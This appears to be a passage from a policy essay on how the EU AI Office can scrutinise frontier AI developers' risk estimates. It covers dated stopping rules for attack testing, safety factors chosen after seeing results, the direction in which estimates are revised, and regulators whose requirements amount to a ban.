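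The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that nothing compels developers to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Either choice could change whether the risk of theft is judged tolerable, so the record should include the stopping rule for attack tests and the date the developer chose it.

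### Signs of misuse

The clearest warning sign is that someone chose the factor after seeing the result. Even with NASA's factor of 5, a developer could report 5.0% by applying it to the median, while a regulator who wanted to refuse could report 50% by applying it to the 95th percentile. Fixing the rule, the factor and the quantity it multiplies before anyone runs the model prevents this, and dated records let outsiders check that it was done.

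Reviewers should also check the direction of revisions. When Finkel wrote his earlier article, every cancer estimate that the EPA had proposed to re-evaluate had come down, generally by about a factor of 10. He later argued that a downward trend can be the honest result of starting high and learning more. A developer that starts from best estimates can't explain a downward trend this way. If its first theft estimate was 6% and three rounds of refinement brought it to 4.9%, the reviewer should ask what the developer would have changed had the first estimate been 4%.

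Caution is harder to spot when it applies to only one option, as in the choice between the old data centre and the new hardware. Comparing the options' uncorrected means usually reveals it.

A regulator can set requirements that no developer could meet, then present each refusal to approve a model as a finding about the company that built it. If a developer with perfect results on every available test would still fail, the requirements amount to a ban. A ban may be the right policy for some models, but the regulator should openly defend it as a ban.
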